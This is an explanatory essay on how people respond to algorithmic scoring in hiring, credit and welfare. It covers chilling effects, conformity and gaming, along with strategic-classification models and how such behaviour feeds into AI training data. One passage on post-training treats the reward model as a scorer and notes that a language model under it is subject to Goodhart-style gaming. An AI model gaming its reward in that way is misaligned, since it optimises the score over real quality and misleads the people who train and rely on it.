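# How people change their behavior when algorithms score them, and what that does to the data AI learns from

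## What algorithmic scoring is and how people can respond to it

Algorithmic scoring is the use of software to rate or rank people in ways that affect what happens to them, such as whether they get an interview, a shift, a loan or a visit from a benefits inspector. American lenders have relied on statistical credit scores for decades, and many scores still come from simple formulas. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have extended scoring to essays, CVs and recorded conversations, which until recently a person had to grade.

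People who know they are being scored may act differently because of it. Researchers disagree about how, and how much, their behavior changes. These changes could also affect AI systems, which learn from records of what people say and do.

### Watching people and scoring them

Scoring depends on observation but goes further than surveillance. A camera over a packing line collects footage that perhaps nobody ever watches. Suppose the employer then buys software that converts the footage into parcels per hour, ranks the packers and gives the best shifts to those at the top. Surveillance leaves people guessing about what will happen if someone looks, while a score also gives them something to aim for because it can rise or fall.

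Some employers use software to monitor workers but not to evaluate them. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, 67% of managers worked at firms with tools that monitor workers, but only 35% worked at firms with tools that evaluate them by setting targets, keeping leaderboards, or rewarding and sanctioning performance. In the United States, the OECD found each kind at about 90% of firms. Overall, 90% of American firms, 79% of firms in the four European countries and 40% of firms in Japan use at least one tool. These figures are a poor guide to how many workers are scored, because they include software that only draws up rotas. Not all of the software involves AI.

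### How far scoring reaches

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that scored job applicants for employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, which measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics fitted a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people already in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 and labeled those who scored lower "do not recommend", which made a hiring manager unlikely to consider them further. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5.

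In 2020, 87.5% of American adults, or 225.3 million people, had a scored credit record, according to the federal consumer-finance regulator's figures in The MortgagePoint's *CFPB Updates Data on Credit Invisibles*. The number without a score is shrinking. In *Methodology Update*, Haughwout, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared two scores for the New York Fed and found that the newer one covers nearly 33 million people whose credit histories were too thin for the older one. The newer model uses rent, utility and other payment data, so a late electricity bill can now count against someone who previously had no score.

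Governments also score people. CNAF, the French family-benefits fund, pays 13.8 million households a month and computes a monthly risk score for every recipient. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the formula as a logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted facts about a case and turns the total into a probability, here the probability of an overpayment of at least €600 that has run for six months or more. Inspectors work from a list ranked from highest to lowest risk, though they may depart from it. In 2024 the list led to 166,000 checks, which made up under 1% of all the fund's checks but 46% of its on-site inspections. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net objects that the system singles out the poorest. It is one of 25 organisations that have asked France's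 highest administrative court to ban the system.

Although inspectors are free to ignore the list, participants at CNAF's ethics committee raised a real risk that the score would qualify as an automated decision if it in fact determines the outcome.

### Why it spreads

Cost explains much of the appeal of algorithmic scoring. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images each, then had both humans and an AI grade the captions. The three human graders, all graduate students, spent an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total, or about $1.56 per caption. The AI grading cost $11.67, or less than a third of a cent per caption, plus a day of one author's time to write and run the code. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage a little, since an employer might need only one human grader, but one grader would still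 cost about 185 times as much as the AI. The savings looked that large even though workers who expected an AI grader wrote longer captions that were worse for their length.

The number of applications also gives employers a reason to use algorithmic scoring. The average job in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications, more than any hiring team could review by hand.

Almog and colleagues also mention consistency, because a fixed model can apply the same evaluation to everyone. In practice, consistency depends on the product. For *Humanless Resources*, published in July 2026, the campaign group Privacy International set up ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms and sent an identical CV to each listing. The scores varied on both platforms, and on one, Talenteria, they varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection.

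### One applicant, six responses

Ana, a hypothetical applicant, wants a job as a data analyst. Software will score her CV and then a recorded video interview, and the recruiter will look only at the highest-scoring applicants.

Ana might start by saying less online. Manatal, the other platform in the Privacy International tests, advertises a feature that gathers applicants' public social media data. Ana does not know whether her employer uses anything like it, so she deletes a post supporting a strike and stops writing about politics, even though the post may never have affected a score. Lawyers and social scientists call this a chilling effect, which means holding back from lawful speech or action for fear that someone will watch, record or penalize it.

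In the interview she conforms. She flattens her accent, leaves out a joke and describes herself as methodical, because she thinks the software favors methodical people. Conformity means changing one's behavior to be closer to what one believes other people, or an assessor, expect, and that belief can be wrong.

She can also game the score by changing what it measures without changing the quality it should capture. For example, she can paste the job advertisement into ChatGPT and submit the CV it writes. When Privacy International tried this, the ChatGPT version outscored the human-written CV on both platforms, even though it named no specific employers or universities. The trade publication HR Dive describes candidates turning to résumé hacks while hiring managers turn to AI to screen out the embellishment. The head of one hiring platform has called this an "AI doom loop".

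Ana could also take a statistics course. That is improvement, because she changes the underlying quality and deserves a better score. Improvement and gaming are hard to tell apart from outside because both raise the score. A Harris Poll for FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, found that 83% of Americans prioritized maintaining or improving their scores in 2026, as reported in Mortgage Professional America's *What falling FICO scores mean for the mortgage industry*. Some presumably paid down debt, while others may have timed their payments so that their balances looked small on the day the lender reported them. The poll result doesn't distinguish between the two.

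A job applicant may avoid being scored by applying only to small firms where a person reads the applications. How much this limits her options depends on how many employers buy from the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten pymetrics-screened jobs got "do not recommend" from all ten, more than would be expected by chance.

Finally, Ana may change nothing. She may never have heard of the software, be unable to guess what it rewards, or have no time because she works two other jobs. Sometimes she has no chance to react. For example, pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any further application within 330 days, so a second employer could get a score for her without her playing the games again.

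### Goodhart, Campbell and the panopticon

Social scientists described the gaming problem long before software screened CVs. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. As long as nobody screens for the word "Python", its presence on a CV is a fair sign that the applicant can program. Once software rewards the word, people who cannot program add it too.

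The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point in the same decade about social indicators such as test scores. Campbell's law holds that the more weight a number carries in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it measures. Goodhart's law does not cover this distortion. For example, a school that drills its pupils for an exam makes the exam less informative and the teaching worse. Both laws describe tendencies and do not predict how quickly a measure becomes unreliable, or whether a particular one will stay reliable because faking a good score takes as much effort as earning one.

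The idea that being watched makes people silent and conformist has a different origin. In the late eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the panopticon, with a ring of cells around a central tower. A guard in the tower could see into any cell without being seen by the prisoners. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault used the design as the basis for a general account of power. He argued that people who can never tell whether they are being watched behave as though they always are, and eventually police themselves.

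The prison analogy fits scoring only in part, because the designers of a score choose which acts raise it. CNAF left out of its formula how often recipients log in to their accounts or phone the fund. Had it counted these, a confused recipient might have hesitated to call for help. But the new formula does count some corrections. The state now pre-fills much of the quarterly income declaration, and the fund multiplies the risk score by 2.9 for recipients who have corrected the pre-filled figures downward at least twice, by an average of more than €150 a month, without a specialist unit having reviewed the change. Some of those corrections will be honest, but a recipient who knows the rule has a reason to leave an overstated income uncorrected.

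### How a language model picks up values

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a very large amount of text through the model, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. No one has to give the model a list of opinions, because predicting text well requires it to reproduce the text's patterns, including which views people state with confidence, which they apologize for and which they seldom write down. At this stage, the model therefore absorbs the values people express in writing, which may differ from the ones they hold.

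Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In a common version, human raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. (Developers increasingly use AI judges as well.) From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a number *r*. They usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

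P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal numbers give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher numbers. The reward model is therefore a scoring algorithm with a language model in Ana's position, and Goodhart's law applies there too. If raters choose the answers they think they ought to prefer, the reward model will also give such answers higher numbers.

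### From score to behavior and back

These pieces form a loop in which a score changes what people do, their behavior becomes data, developers fit a model to the data, and the model helps produce the next score. Each of Ana's responses would affect the data differently. Deleting her post would leave a gap. Using ChatGPT to write her CV would weaken the link between what a CV contains and what its owner can do, but taking the statistics course would not. If she left, she would no longer appear in the data.

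Institutions that score people know that a model's scores can shape the data it later learns from, and they try to prevent this. CNAF keeps its model unchanged for several years to rule out feedback, and fits it to random checks on 12,000 files so that the data do not simply reflect where inspectors chose to look. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, found that none of the 13 banks at the European Central Bank's workshops on AI in lending and fraud detection let a model keep learning after deployment.

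These precautions deal with part of the problem. The random checks in France cover October 2021 to March 2023, but the previous scoring model had been running since late 2019. Random selection corrects for how inspectors choose whom to visit, but not for any changes recipients had already made during two years of being scored. They may have changed very little, since the fund had refused to release the source code of the algorithm then in use.

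The longer form of the loop passes through language models, and nobody supervises it in the same way. Talenteria advertises that it uses ChatGPT for initial screening, and applicants use ChatGPT to write what the platform screens. Annotators also write image captions like those in the Almog experiment to train other AI systems. Text of this kind can reach training data, but it is far less clear how much does and whether it is enough to matter.

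Researchers hold four competing views of how people respond to algorithmic scoring. The first is that people fall silent and become more alike. The second is that they game the measure, and the third is that they improve if the score is well designed. The fourth is that most people change little because they do not notice the score, do not understand it or do not care. Some people also leave the scored system. None of the four views centers on leaving, but it can make any of them look stronger or weaker by removing people from the sample.

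A single person can fit all four on different days, so the dispute is over which is typical and under which conditions. Much depends on whether people know that a score exists and what raises it, and on whether they find it easier to change the appearance or the substance. It is also unsettled whether people who conform for long enough become sincere. This matters for AI training because text that misstates its writers' values misleads a model about those values, while text from sincere converts does not. If the behavior does mislead, model builders would need to know whether the distortion is large enough to detect and whether the data would let them correct it.

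## The view that being scored makes people silent and alike

Ana, the job applicant, deleted her post about a strike without knowing whether any software would ever read it. People who hold the first view think this kind of caution is the usual response to being scored. They argue that anyone who suspects there is a record somebody could use against them will keep lawful opinions to themselves and try to do what others expect. Their best evidence comes from research on surveillance, so the view depends on how far those findings apply to people who are scored.

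### Silence and compliance

The idea of a chilling effect became prominent in American law in the 1950s and 1960s, when the Supreme Court struck down laws of the McCarthy and civil rights eras for deterring protected speech. Many lawyers still rely on the account that the legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave in 1978, which describes a chill only as a loss of speech. In his account, people avoid saying things that are legal because they cannot be sure what a vague law forbids or how a court will apply it.

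The legal scholar Jon Penney thinks chilling effects produce speech as well as suppress it. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to his book *Chilling Effects: Repression, Conformity, and Power in the Digital Age*, he argues that a chilling effect is a powerful form of conformity. People under threat look for safety by acting as they think others would, or as they think someone expects them to. Some say nothing, and others say the approved thing. Penney borrows a word from another legal scholar, Julie Cohen, and calls the chill "productive" because it generates compliant speech.

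Whether people stay silent or misstate their views matters to anyone who later uses the record. Suppose an employer monitors the staff chat. An employee who stays out of an argument about pay leaves no record of her opinion. If she instead praises a pay policy she privately dislikes, which is preference falsification, the record of her opinion is false.

Penney names four factors that cause chilling effects: observation, uncertainty about the rules, threats aimed at the person, and the power of whoever is watching or threatening. He expects someone who faces several of these at once to conform more than someone who faces only one. He also believes that people often conform without noticing, which would make surveys a poor way to detect conformity.

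Conformity does not always make speech milder. Penney points out that people who feel threatened may become more extreme if their own group is extreme. "Alike" therefore means like the group whose approval or protection a person wants, so a country's factions could each become more uniform while moving further apart. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because almost any change in speech can count as conformity to some group unless the researcher says beforehand which group people will follow.

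In *Chilling Effects of Trump's War on Free Speech* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier describe how, under the second Trump administration, professors have rewritten syllabuses and researchers have edited grant applications to remove words that might attract federal scrutiny. Applying for a grant comes close to being scored, since an assessor decides who gets the money. But Penney and Schneier do not count such cases or compare the new versions with what the same people wrote before.

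American judges have tended to dismiss chilling effects from surveillance as speculative, as the Supreme Court did in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* in 2013. To answer the judges, researchers need to show how knowing about surveillance changes behavior, and then measure the change.

### How a news story can stop someone from posting

In the summer of 2020, President Trump suspended the renewal of some temporary work visas. A graduate student wrote on Twitter that they had wanted to comment on the news but kept quiet for fear of hurting their own visa renewal. Büchi, Festic and Latzer use this case to introduce their model in *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (2022). They use "dataveillance" to mean the automatic, continuous collection and analysis of the traces people leave online, by companies as well as governments.

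The process starts when something makes data collection noticeable, such as a news report or an advertisement that matches a recent search too closely. People then feel more watched, whether or not anyone is watching. They can more easily imagine that a post or a search could harm them, and they judge the harm more likely. Posting seems like a worse idea, so they intend to post less, and sometimes they hold back. Büchi and colleagues take the later steps from the theory of planned behavior, a standard social psychology model in which people's beliefs about the consequences of an act shape their attitude to it, which in turn shapes what they intend to do.

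The model can fail at any of these steps. People have no reason to hold back if they never hear about the data collection, or if they hear about it but cannot imagine any harm from it.

Büchi and colleagues also propose a way for brief reactions to add up. After a scandal, people become much more careful, then mostly return to their old habits. If they never quite return, each scandal lowers the normal level of free communication a little:

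new level = original level − the sum of the unrecovered losses

For example, a town's residents might post 100 frank comments a day. A scandal cuts this to 80, and it climbs back to 98. After a second, similar scandal, it settles at 96. Each lasting loss would be hard to detect, and a new scandal does more damage if it comes before people have recovered from the last one. This part of the model is a hypothesis, and Büchi and colleagues themselves cite research showing that public interest in privacy was short-lived after the Snowden revelations of 2013.

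In a survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users in late 2018 and early 2019, about 45% agreed that they do not always share their opinion online because the data traces could harm them, and 20% agreed that they avoid looking up certain topics for the same reason. Each statement combined a behavior with a reason for it, so a respondent who seldom posts out of shyness or boredom could easily agree that data traces are the reason.

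### Wikipedia after the Snowden revelations

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gave Penney a chance to study behavior directly. The documents revealed mass surveillance programs, including one that took data from nine large American internet companies. *Chilling Effects* (2016) compares the monthly views of Wikipedia articles on 48 topics before and after the leak. Penney chose topics that the US Department of Homeland Security had said it tracked on social media, according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News.

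In this design, called an interrupted time series, the researcher works out the trend before an event and checks whether the numbers jump or change direction when it happens. Penney found an immediate and statistically significant fall. Views dropped by nearly 30%, and by more for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive, according to *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from Citizen Lab, the research institute where he was a fellow.

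The study's main strength is that the readers did not know they were being studied. Fear also explains the larger fall for sensitive topics better than a general loss of interest in Wikipedia does. But the whole world heard about the NSA at once, so Penney had no comparison group of readers who had not heard. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, which could have affected the results.

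Page views also don't show how many people stayed away. In his book, Penney writes that the surveillance chilled tens of millions of people, perhaps more, but the data were about 81 million views of 48 articles, and one reader can account for many views. Some readers may also have looked for the same information another way. Rosso and colleagues found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not profile its users, rose sharply in the same month.

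### Experiments in the United States and Switzerland

Experiments can supply the missing comparison group. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a journalism professor at Wayne State University, ran an early one for *Under Surveillance* (2016), giving 255 Americans an online questionnaire. Groups read different messages about government surveillance, as Motherboard reported, and then everyone saw the same invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State.

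Stoycheff studied how surveillance affects the "spiral of silence", a theory from the 1970s that people who think they hold a minority opinion keep quiet because they fear isolation. Participants who had read that the government might monitor them were especially reluctant to post if their views differed from the majority's. The pattern depended on what they thought of surveillance. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that people who supported it spoke up more when they agreed with the majority and less when they disagreed. People who merely tolerated it did the same to a lesser degree, and the two groups made up most of the sample.

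If this result holds up, surveillance makes people seem to agree more than they do, because majority opinions are overrepresented online even if the total amount of talk hardly changes. But 255 people is a small sample to divide by both opinion and attitude to surveillance, and Stoycheff asked about a post that nobody would actually read.

Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed a larger sample for longer in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026). They recruited German-speaking Swiss internet users, representative by age, gender and education, and told them the study was about reading news online. Over six weeks in 2023, participants received 19 prompts, each with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic. Each article had two versions, and a random draw gave participants a 70% chance of seeing the one that mentioned data collection. For instance, one version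 covered new abortion bans in American states, while the version that mentioned data collection covered women deleting their period-tracking apps because they feared the data could be used against them. The analysis includes the 827 people who completed at least 12 prompts.

After each article, participants rated how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the topic online. They also said whether they would feel comfortable searching for information about it, and those who said yes had to paste in a link they had found. For some topics, the researchers asked a personal question, such as whether the participant had been vaccinated against COVID, and recorded who declined to answer.

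The same people were less open after reading about data collection than after reading the other kind of article. Their comfort with sharing opinions fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds of being comfortable with a search fell by 13%, which would lower an 80% chance to about 78%. The odds of answering the personal question fell by 23%. Daoust Braun et al. (2026) note that effects in this field tend to be small.

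Comparisons between people were less clear. Participants who happened to see more of the articles about data collection were somewhat less comfortable searching, but did not differ significantly in sharing opinions or answering personal questions. Festic and colleagues conclude that chilling effects are mainly momentary reactions and do not necessarily become lasting differences between people.

Exposure varied little between people, which limited this second comparison. Everyone had the same 70% chance of seeing an article about data collection at each prompt, so most people saw a similar number, typically around 13. For sharing opinions, the estimated difference between a person who saw only these articles and one who saw none was 0.42 points, which is larger than the effect within individuals but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a lasting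 chill, though there was no clear sign of one building up. Over the six weeks, comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.2 points, perhaps because participants got used to the study, while willingness to answer personal questions fell.

Another result fits the model of Büchi and colleagues less well. Reading about data collection raised people's general sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, about a quarter as much as it lowered their comfort with sharing opinions. Perhaps most of them already felt watched, and the articles affected their comfort by making a particular topic seem risky. An article about women deleting period-tracking apps describes a specific way data can cause harm, which may matter more than a vague feeling of exposure.

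### Who went quiet in Kazakhstan

Speaking openly is riskier in Kazakhstan, where the government has intercepted internet traffic and security forces killed hundreds of people during the protests of January 2022. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) describes an online survey experiment with 5,025 people there in November 2023. One randomly chosen group read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity. A second read that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and a third got only the standard instructions. Everyone then answered three politically sensitive questions and a harmless one about working more than 50 hours a week, with the option to choose "prefer not to answer" each time.

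Reminding people of surveillance raised the share of sensitive questions they declined to answer by 3.3 percentage points, from about 30%. It had no effect on the question about working hours, so it did not simply make people less willing to answer the survey. Most of the increase came from a question about whether taking part in protests for political change is justified. The effect was statistically insignificant for a question about helping Russia avoid sanctions and only marginal for one about the invasion of Ukraine.

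People who followed foreign media reacted most to the reminder, which raised their refusals by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 points among people who used only domestic media. Karpa suggests that well-informed citizens know better which questions are dangerous. But followers of foreign media were also more willing to answer before the reminder, and Karpa's estimates imply that even after it they refused about nine points less often than users of domestic media. Users of domestic media therefore censored themselves most, and they may have reacted little because they were already withholding so much. Higher education made no statistically significant difference to the reaction.

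The promise of encryption had no detectable effect on refusals, which differed from the control group's by 0.3 points. Karpa thinks this is because people feel a loss of privacy more strongly than a gain, though he adds that the privacy message may have been weaker. Respondents may also have doubted the survey company's promise, since their state has tried to decrypt web traffic.

Karpa's figures also provide a rough check on Penney's claim that a chill produces compliant speech. If the reminder had pushed people toward the safe answer, more should have said that protest is unjustified. Instead, that share fell by 1.4 points, while the share calling protest justified fell by 2.5 points. Some people may have switched to the safe answer while others left it for "prefer not to answer", but the overall shift was toward not answering. This was an easy choice because respondents faced no penalty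 for declining.

Fear can also have the opposite effect. Festic and colleagues cite a survey by Mak and colleagues of 504 people in Hong Kong, conducted before and after the national security law took effect. The survey found no direct chilling effect on what people expressed. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but that fear led them to protect their privacy better and participate more in politics.

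### What activists told the United Nations

The best evidence for compliant speech comes from interviews and testimony. *Pushed into the Shadows* (2026) draws on accounts from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states. Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, collected the accounts with the academics Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray. According to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*, all 152 people had been targets of digital surveillance.

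Many of the changes they described fall short of silence. Romero (2026) explains in *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide* that groups adopt softer, less critical language to avoid smears and arrests. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report*, which summarizes the report Romero took to the Human Rights Council in June, adds that critical vocabulary disappears from campaign materials and donor reports, and that some groups relabel human rights work as neutral "aid". Some organizations have deleted their websites and archives to protect their staff, which also removes what the organizations wrote when they felt freer to speak.

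Testimony of this kind helps show what people do and why. An analyst counting posts would miss that a group had replaced "human rights" with "aid", or might mistake the new wording for a change of mission. But the testimony cannot show how common the behavior is, because Romero and her co-authors sought out people who had already been targeted, without a comparison group. An activist with spyware on her phone has far more reason for caution than an applicant who suspects that software is reading her CV.

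### From being watched to being scored

None of the participants in these studies received a score. No one ranked Wikipedia's readers, and Karpa's respondents lost no benefits for approving of protest. A critic can fairly say that the studies are about fear of the state, and that credit scores and hiring tests are different and much milder.

Part of the explanation does apply to scoring. In the model of Büchi and colleagues, people hold back because they know about data collection and expect some uncertain harm from it. Applicants are in that position when they know that a recruiter's software gathers social media posts, but not what it does with them. So was the visa student, who feared a bad decision on an application. Penney's factors of uncertainty and power are also present when an employer or a benefits office uses a secret formula. Romero's report treats social scoring as part of the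 same problem and recommends that states prohibit it.

The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, is a closer parallel. The firm used data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles to build psychological profiles of voters and target them with advertising, which is a form of automated classification. Penney cites a survey of over 2,200 American social media users, taken a few months after the story broke in 2018. In it, 42% said they had changed their behavior on Facebook because of the scandal, and 25% said they were censoring their posts. These are self-reports, and they are responses to a scandal that had been in the news for weeks, while most scoring gets no such publicity.

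The chilling effect should be weaker where people do not notice the score, as when pymetrics reused an applicant's old game results. Büchi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people are more susceptible to the effect when they think a human, or something humanlike, is watching. A formula that ranks benefit files may therefore inhibit people less than an inspector would, even if its consequences are worse. Scores that people see often could inhibit them more. A delivery driver who gets a new rating after every shift is reminded of the scoring every day and, on the model of Büchi and colleagues, would have little time to recover between ratings.

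To conform to a particular target, people need some belief about what raises their score and what a higher score brings, not just a sense of being watched. Without that belief, Ana would have had no reason to call herself methodical and not creative. A vague sense of surveillance can make her cautious, but she would fall back on ordinary ideas of what is respectable. If applicants guess differently about what raises their scores, a secret score might even make them less alike.

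Scoring also makes silence riskier. Karpa's respondents could decline a question and still be paid, and a Wikipedia reader could choose not to open an article, but Ana risks her score if she leaves an interview question blank. Where a score penalizes missing answers, people who are afraid have to say something, so scoring should produce less silence than surveillance does and more of the compliant speech that Penney describes. The experiments do not test this, because all of them left people free to hold back. Applicants who know which answers earn points also have a reason to give them even if they are not afraid.

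## The view that people game the score

The gaming view holds that people weigh the benefits of a higher score against the money or effort needed to get it, and pursue it if the benefits are greater, whether or not they deserve it. Computer scientists and economists have used this idea to build mathematical models that predict who will game a score and by how much, and to work out how the designer should respond. Most of the support for the view comes from these models, which assume that people calculate in this way, and few studies check whether they do.

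### A game in which the designer moves first

Children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to choose its pupils. Parents who heard about this could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between the designer of a classifier and the people it classifies. The paper's title became the name of the field that studies classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort changing their features to get a better result.

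The designer moves first and publishes a classifier *f*, which either accepts a person (+1) or rejects them (−1). Each person looks at the classifier and decides whether to change their features from *x* to some other features *y*, at a cost of c(x, y). They choose whatever leaves them best off:

new features = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so nobody pays more than 2. The designer foresees all this and picks the classifier that will be right most often once everyone has responded:

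best classifier = the f that maximizes P[f(new features) = h(x)]

Here h(x) is the correct verdict on the person's original features. The model assumes the changes never make anyone more deserving, although later models allow people to improve.

Suppose a loan is worth $1,000 to a borrower and raising one's credit score by tricks costs $20 a point. People whose score was 600 or more before any tricks are truly creditworthy, and the rest are not. An applicant who wants the loan compares two amounts:

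gain = $1,000 − $20 × (points needed to reach the bar)

If the lender sets the bar at 600, an applicant at 560 can spend $800 to reach it and still come out $200 ahead. An applicant at 550 would break even. Hardt and colleagues assume that this applicant won't try to raise their score, but the arithmetic is simpler if the applicant does, so that everyone at 550 or above gets a loan. The lender then accepts all the uncreditworthy people between 550 and 599.

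The lender can fix this by raising the cutoff to 650. Someone at 599 would then have to spend $1,020 on tricks to get a loan worth $1,000, so they give up. For someone at 600, the tricks are just worth the money. Everyone who gets a loan is creditworthy again, but creditworthy people with scores from 600 to 649 must now pay for tricks to get one.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a designer can do something similar in many settings. If the designer knows how much it costs people to change their features and has enough correctly labeled examples, an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best accuracy that gaming allows. The proof requires "separable" costs, which roughly means that each set of features has a price and a person pays the difference between the old price and the new one. Credit points at $20 each meet this condition. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020)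 criticizes the condition as unrealistic because it implies that, between any two sets of features, moving in at least one direction is free, whereas switching between nursing and accountancy takes retraining in both directions. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues show that even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

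They also tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They rated 15 features by how hard each would be for spammers to change. Spammers could easily write more words, for example, but would lose revenue by removing a link. The algorithm beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, and even when the ratings were partly wrong. The reviews were real, but the researchers used a formula to calculate how spammers would react, so the test cannot show that spammers would actually react this way.

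### What creditworthy people pay

The same solution looks odd when applied to the books. If books cost $5 each and a school place is worth $1,000, the school should demand 200 more books than a deserving family normally owns. The school would choose the right children, but many deserving families would have to buy books they don't read.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the social burden. They define it as the average, over everyone who deserves acceptance, of the least they would have to pay to get it:

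social burden = E[lowest cost of being accepted | the person deserves acceptance]

Suppose there is one creditworthy applicant at every score from 600 to 699. With the bar at 600, none of them has to pay anything, so the average burden is zero. With the bar at 625, it is $65 per applicant, and at 650 it is $255. Paying this money does not make anyone more likely to repay a loan. The average includes people who would refuse to pay.

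Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off holds for a broad class of costs. Any accuracy a lender gains by accounting for gaming increases the social burden. The bar that is best for the lender is also the most burdensome one worth considering, because raising it further would reduce accuracy too. They argue that institutions should often choose a bar between that one and the one they would set if they ignored gaming. For example, a disaster aid agency loses money to people who game its criteria, but stricter criteria would burden people who have just lost their homes.

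They also suggest raising a threshold gradually when people need time to learn how to game it. For instance, some self-published romance authors traded tips in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. A designer who assumed that every author already knew the tricks would have penalized those outside the groups.

### When some people pay more than others

So far everyone has paid $20 a point. Now suppose a second group pays $40, perhaps because its members have less spare cash or know fewer people who understand credit scores. They will buy at most 25 points. With the bar at 650, creditworthy members of this group who start below 625 would have to pay more to qualify than the loan is worth to them.

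*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a designer who has to use one rule for everyone. A lender, for example, usually can't set a different cutoff for each group, especially where the law protects the group. The table shows what happens if each group has one applicant at every score.

| Bar | $20 group gets loans from | $40 group gets loans from | Uncreditworthy people accepted | Creditworthy people rejected |
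|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 | 575 | 75 | 0 |
| 625 | 575 | 600 | 25 | 0 |
| 640 | 590 | 615 | 10 | 15 |
| 650 | 600 | 625 | 0 | 25 |

A bar of 650 sorts the $20 group without error, and a bar of 625 does the same for the $40 group. A bar outside this range only adds errors, so a lender who wants accuracy chooses one within it. With any bar in the range, every uncreditworthy person who gets a loan is from the $20 group, which can game the score more cheaply, and every creditworthy person who is refused is from the $40 group. Hu and colleagues prove that errors always fall this way in their model, even when the designer knows both groups' costs. In the loan example, the lender makes 25 errors wherever it sets the bar between 625 and 650. If it cares equally about both kinds of error, it has no reason of its own to prefer one end of the range, but its choice decides which group gains or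 loses.

The social burden is unequal too. At a bar of 650, it averages $510 in the $40 group, twice the average in the other group. Milli and colleagues prove that raising the bar widens such gaps. They also show that a gap can arise even when everyone pays the same per point. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so more of them would have to raise their scores to reach a given bar. The scores and repayments were real, but the researchers assumed the price of a point and did not measure how much either group actually spent.

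A subsidy for the group with higher costs can help the lender without helping any applicant. Suppose the bar is at 625 and the lender offers to cover half the costs of the group that pays $40 a point. Both groups now pay $20 a point, so the lender can move the bar to 650 and make no errors. But a member of the subsidized group who starts at 610 used to pay $600 for 15 points and now pays $800 for 40, and someone who starts at 640 used to pay nothing and now pays $200. In the other group, people who start between 575 and 599 lose their loans, and those who start between 600 and 649 pay more. The lender is better off only if the added accuracy is worth more to it than the subsidy.

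Hu and colleagues prove, with examples, that this can happen, but it isn't inevitable. If the bar had been at 650 from the start, the same subsidy would have halved the group's costs and let in its creditworthy members between 600 and 624. The harm comes from raising the bar along with the subsidy. Subsidies that lower the cost of real improvement but not of tricks can also work differently. *To Give or Not to Give* (2025) finds that they narrow the gap between groups if they are large enough.

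### Why higher stakes can make a score less informative

The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik reach a related result from the observer's side. *Muddled Information* (2019) describes people who differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push their action above that level. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) uses the example of web search, where the natural action is a site's true relevance to a query, and gaming ability covers both how easily its owners can optimize the site for search engines and how willing they are to do so.

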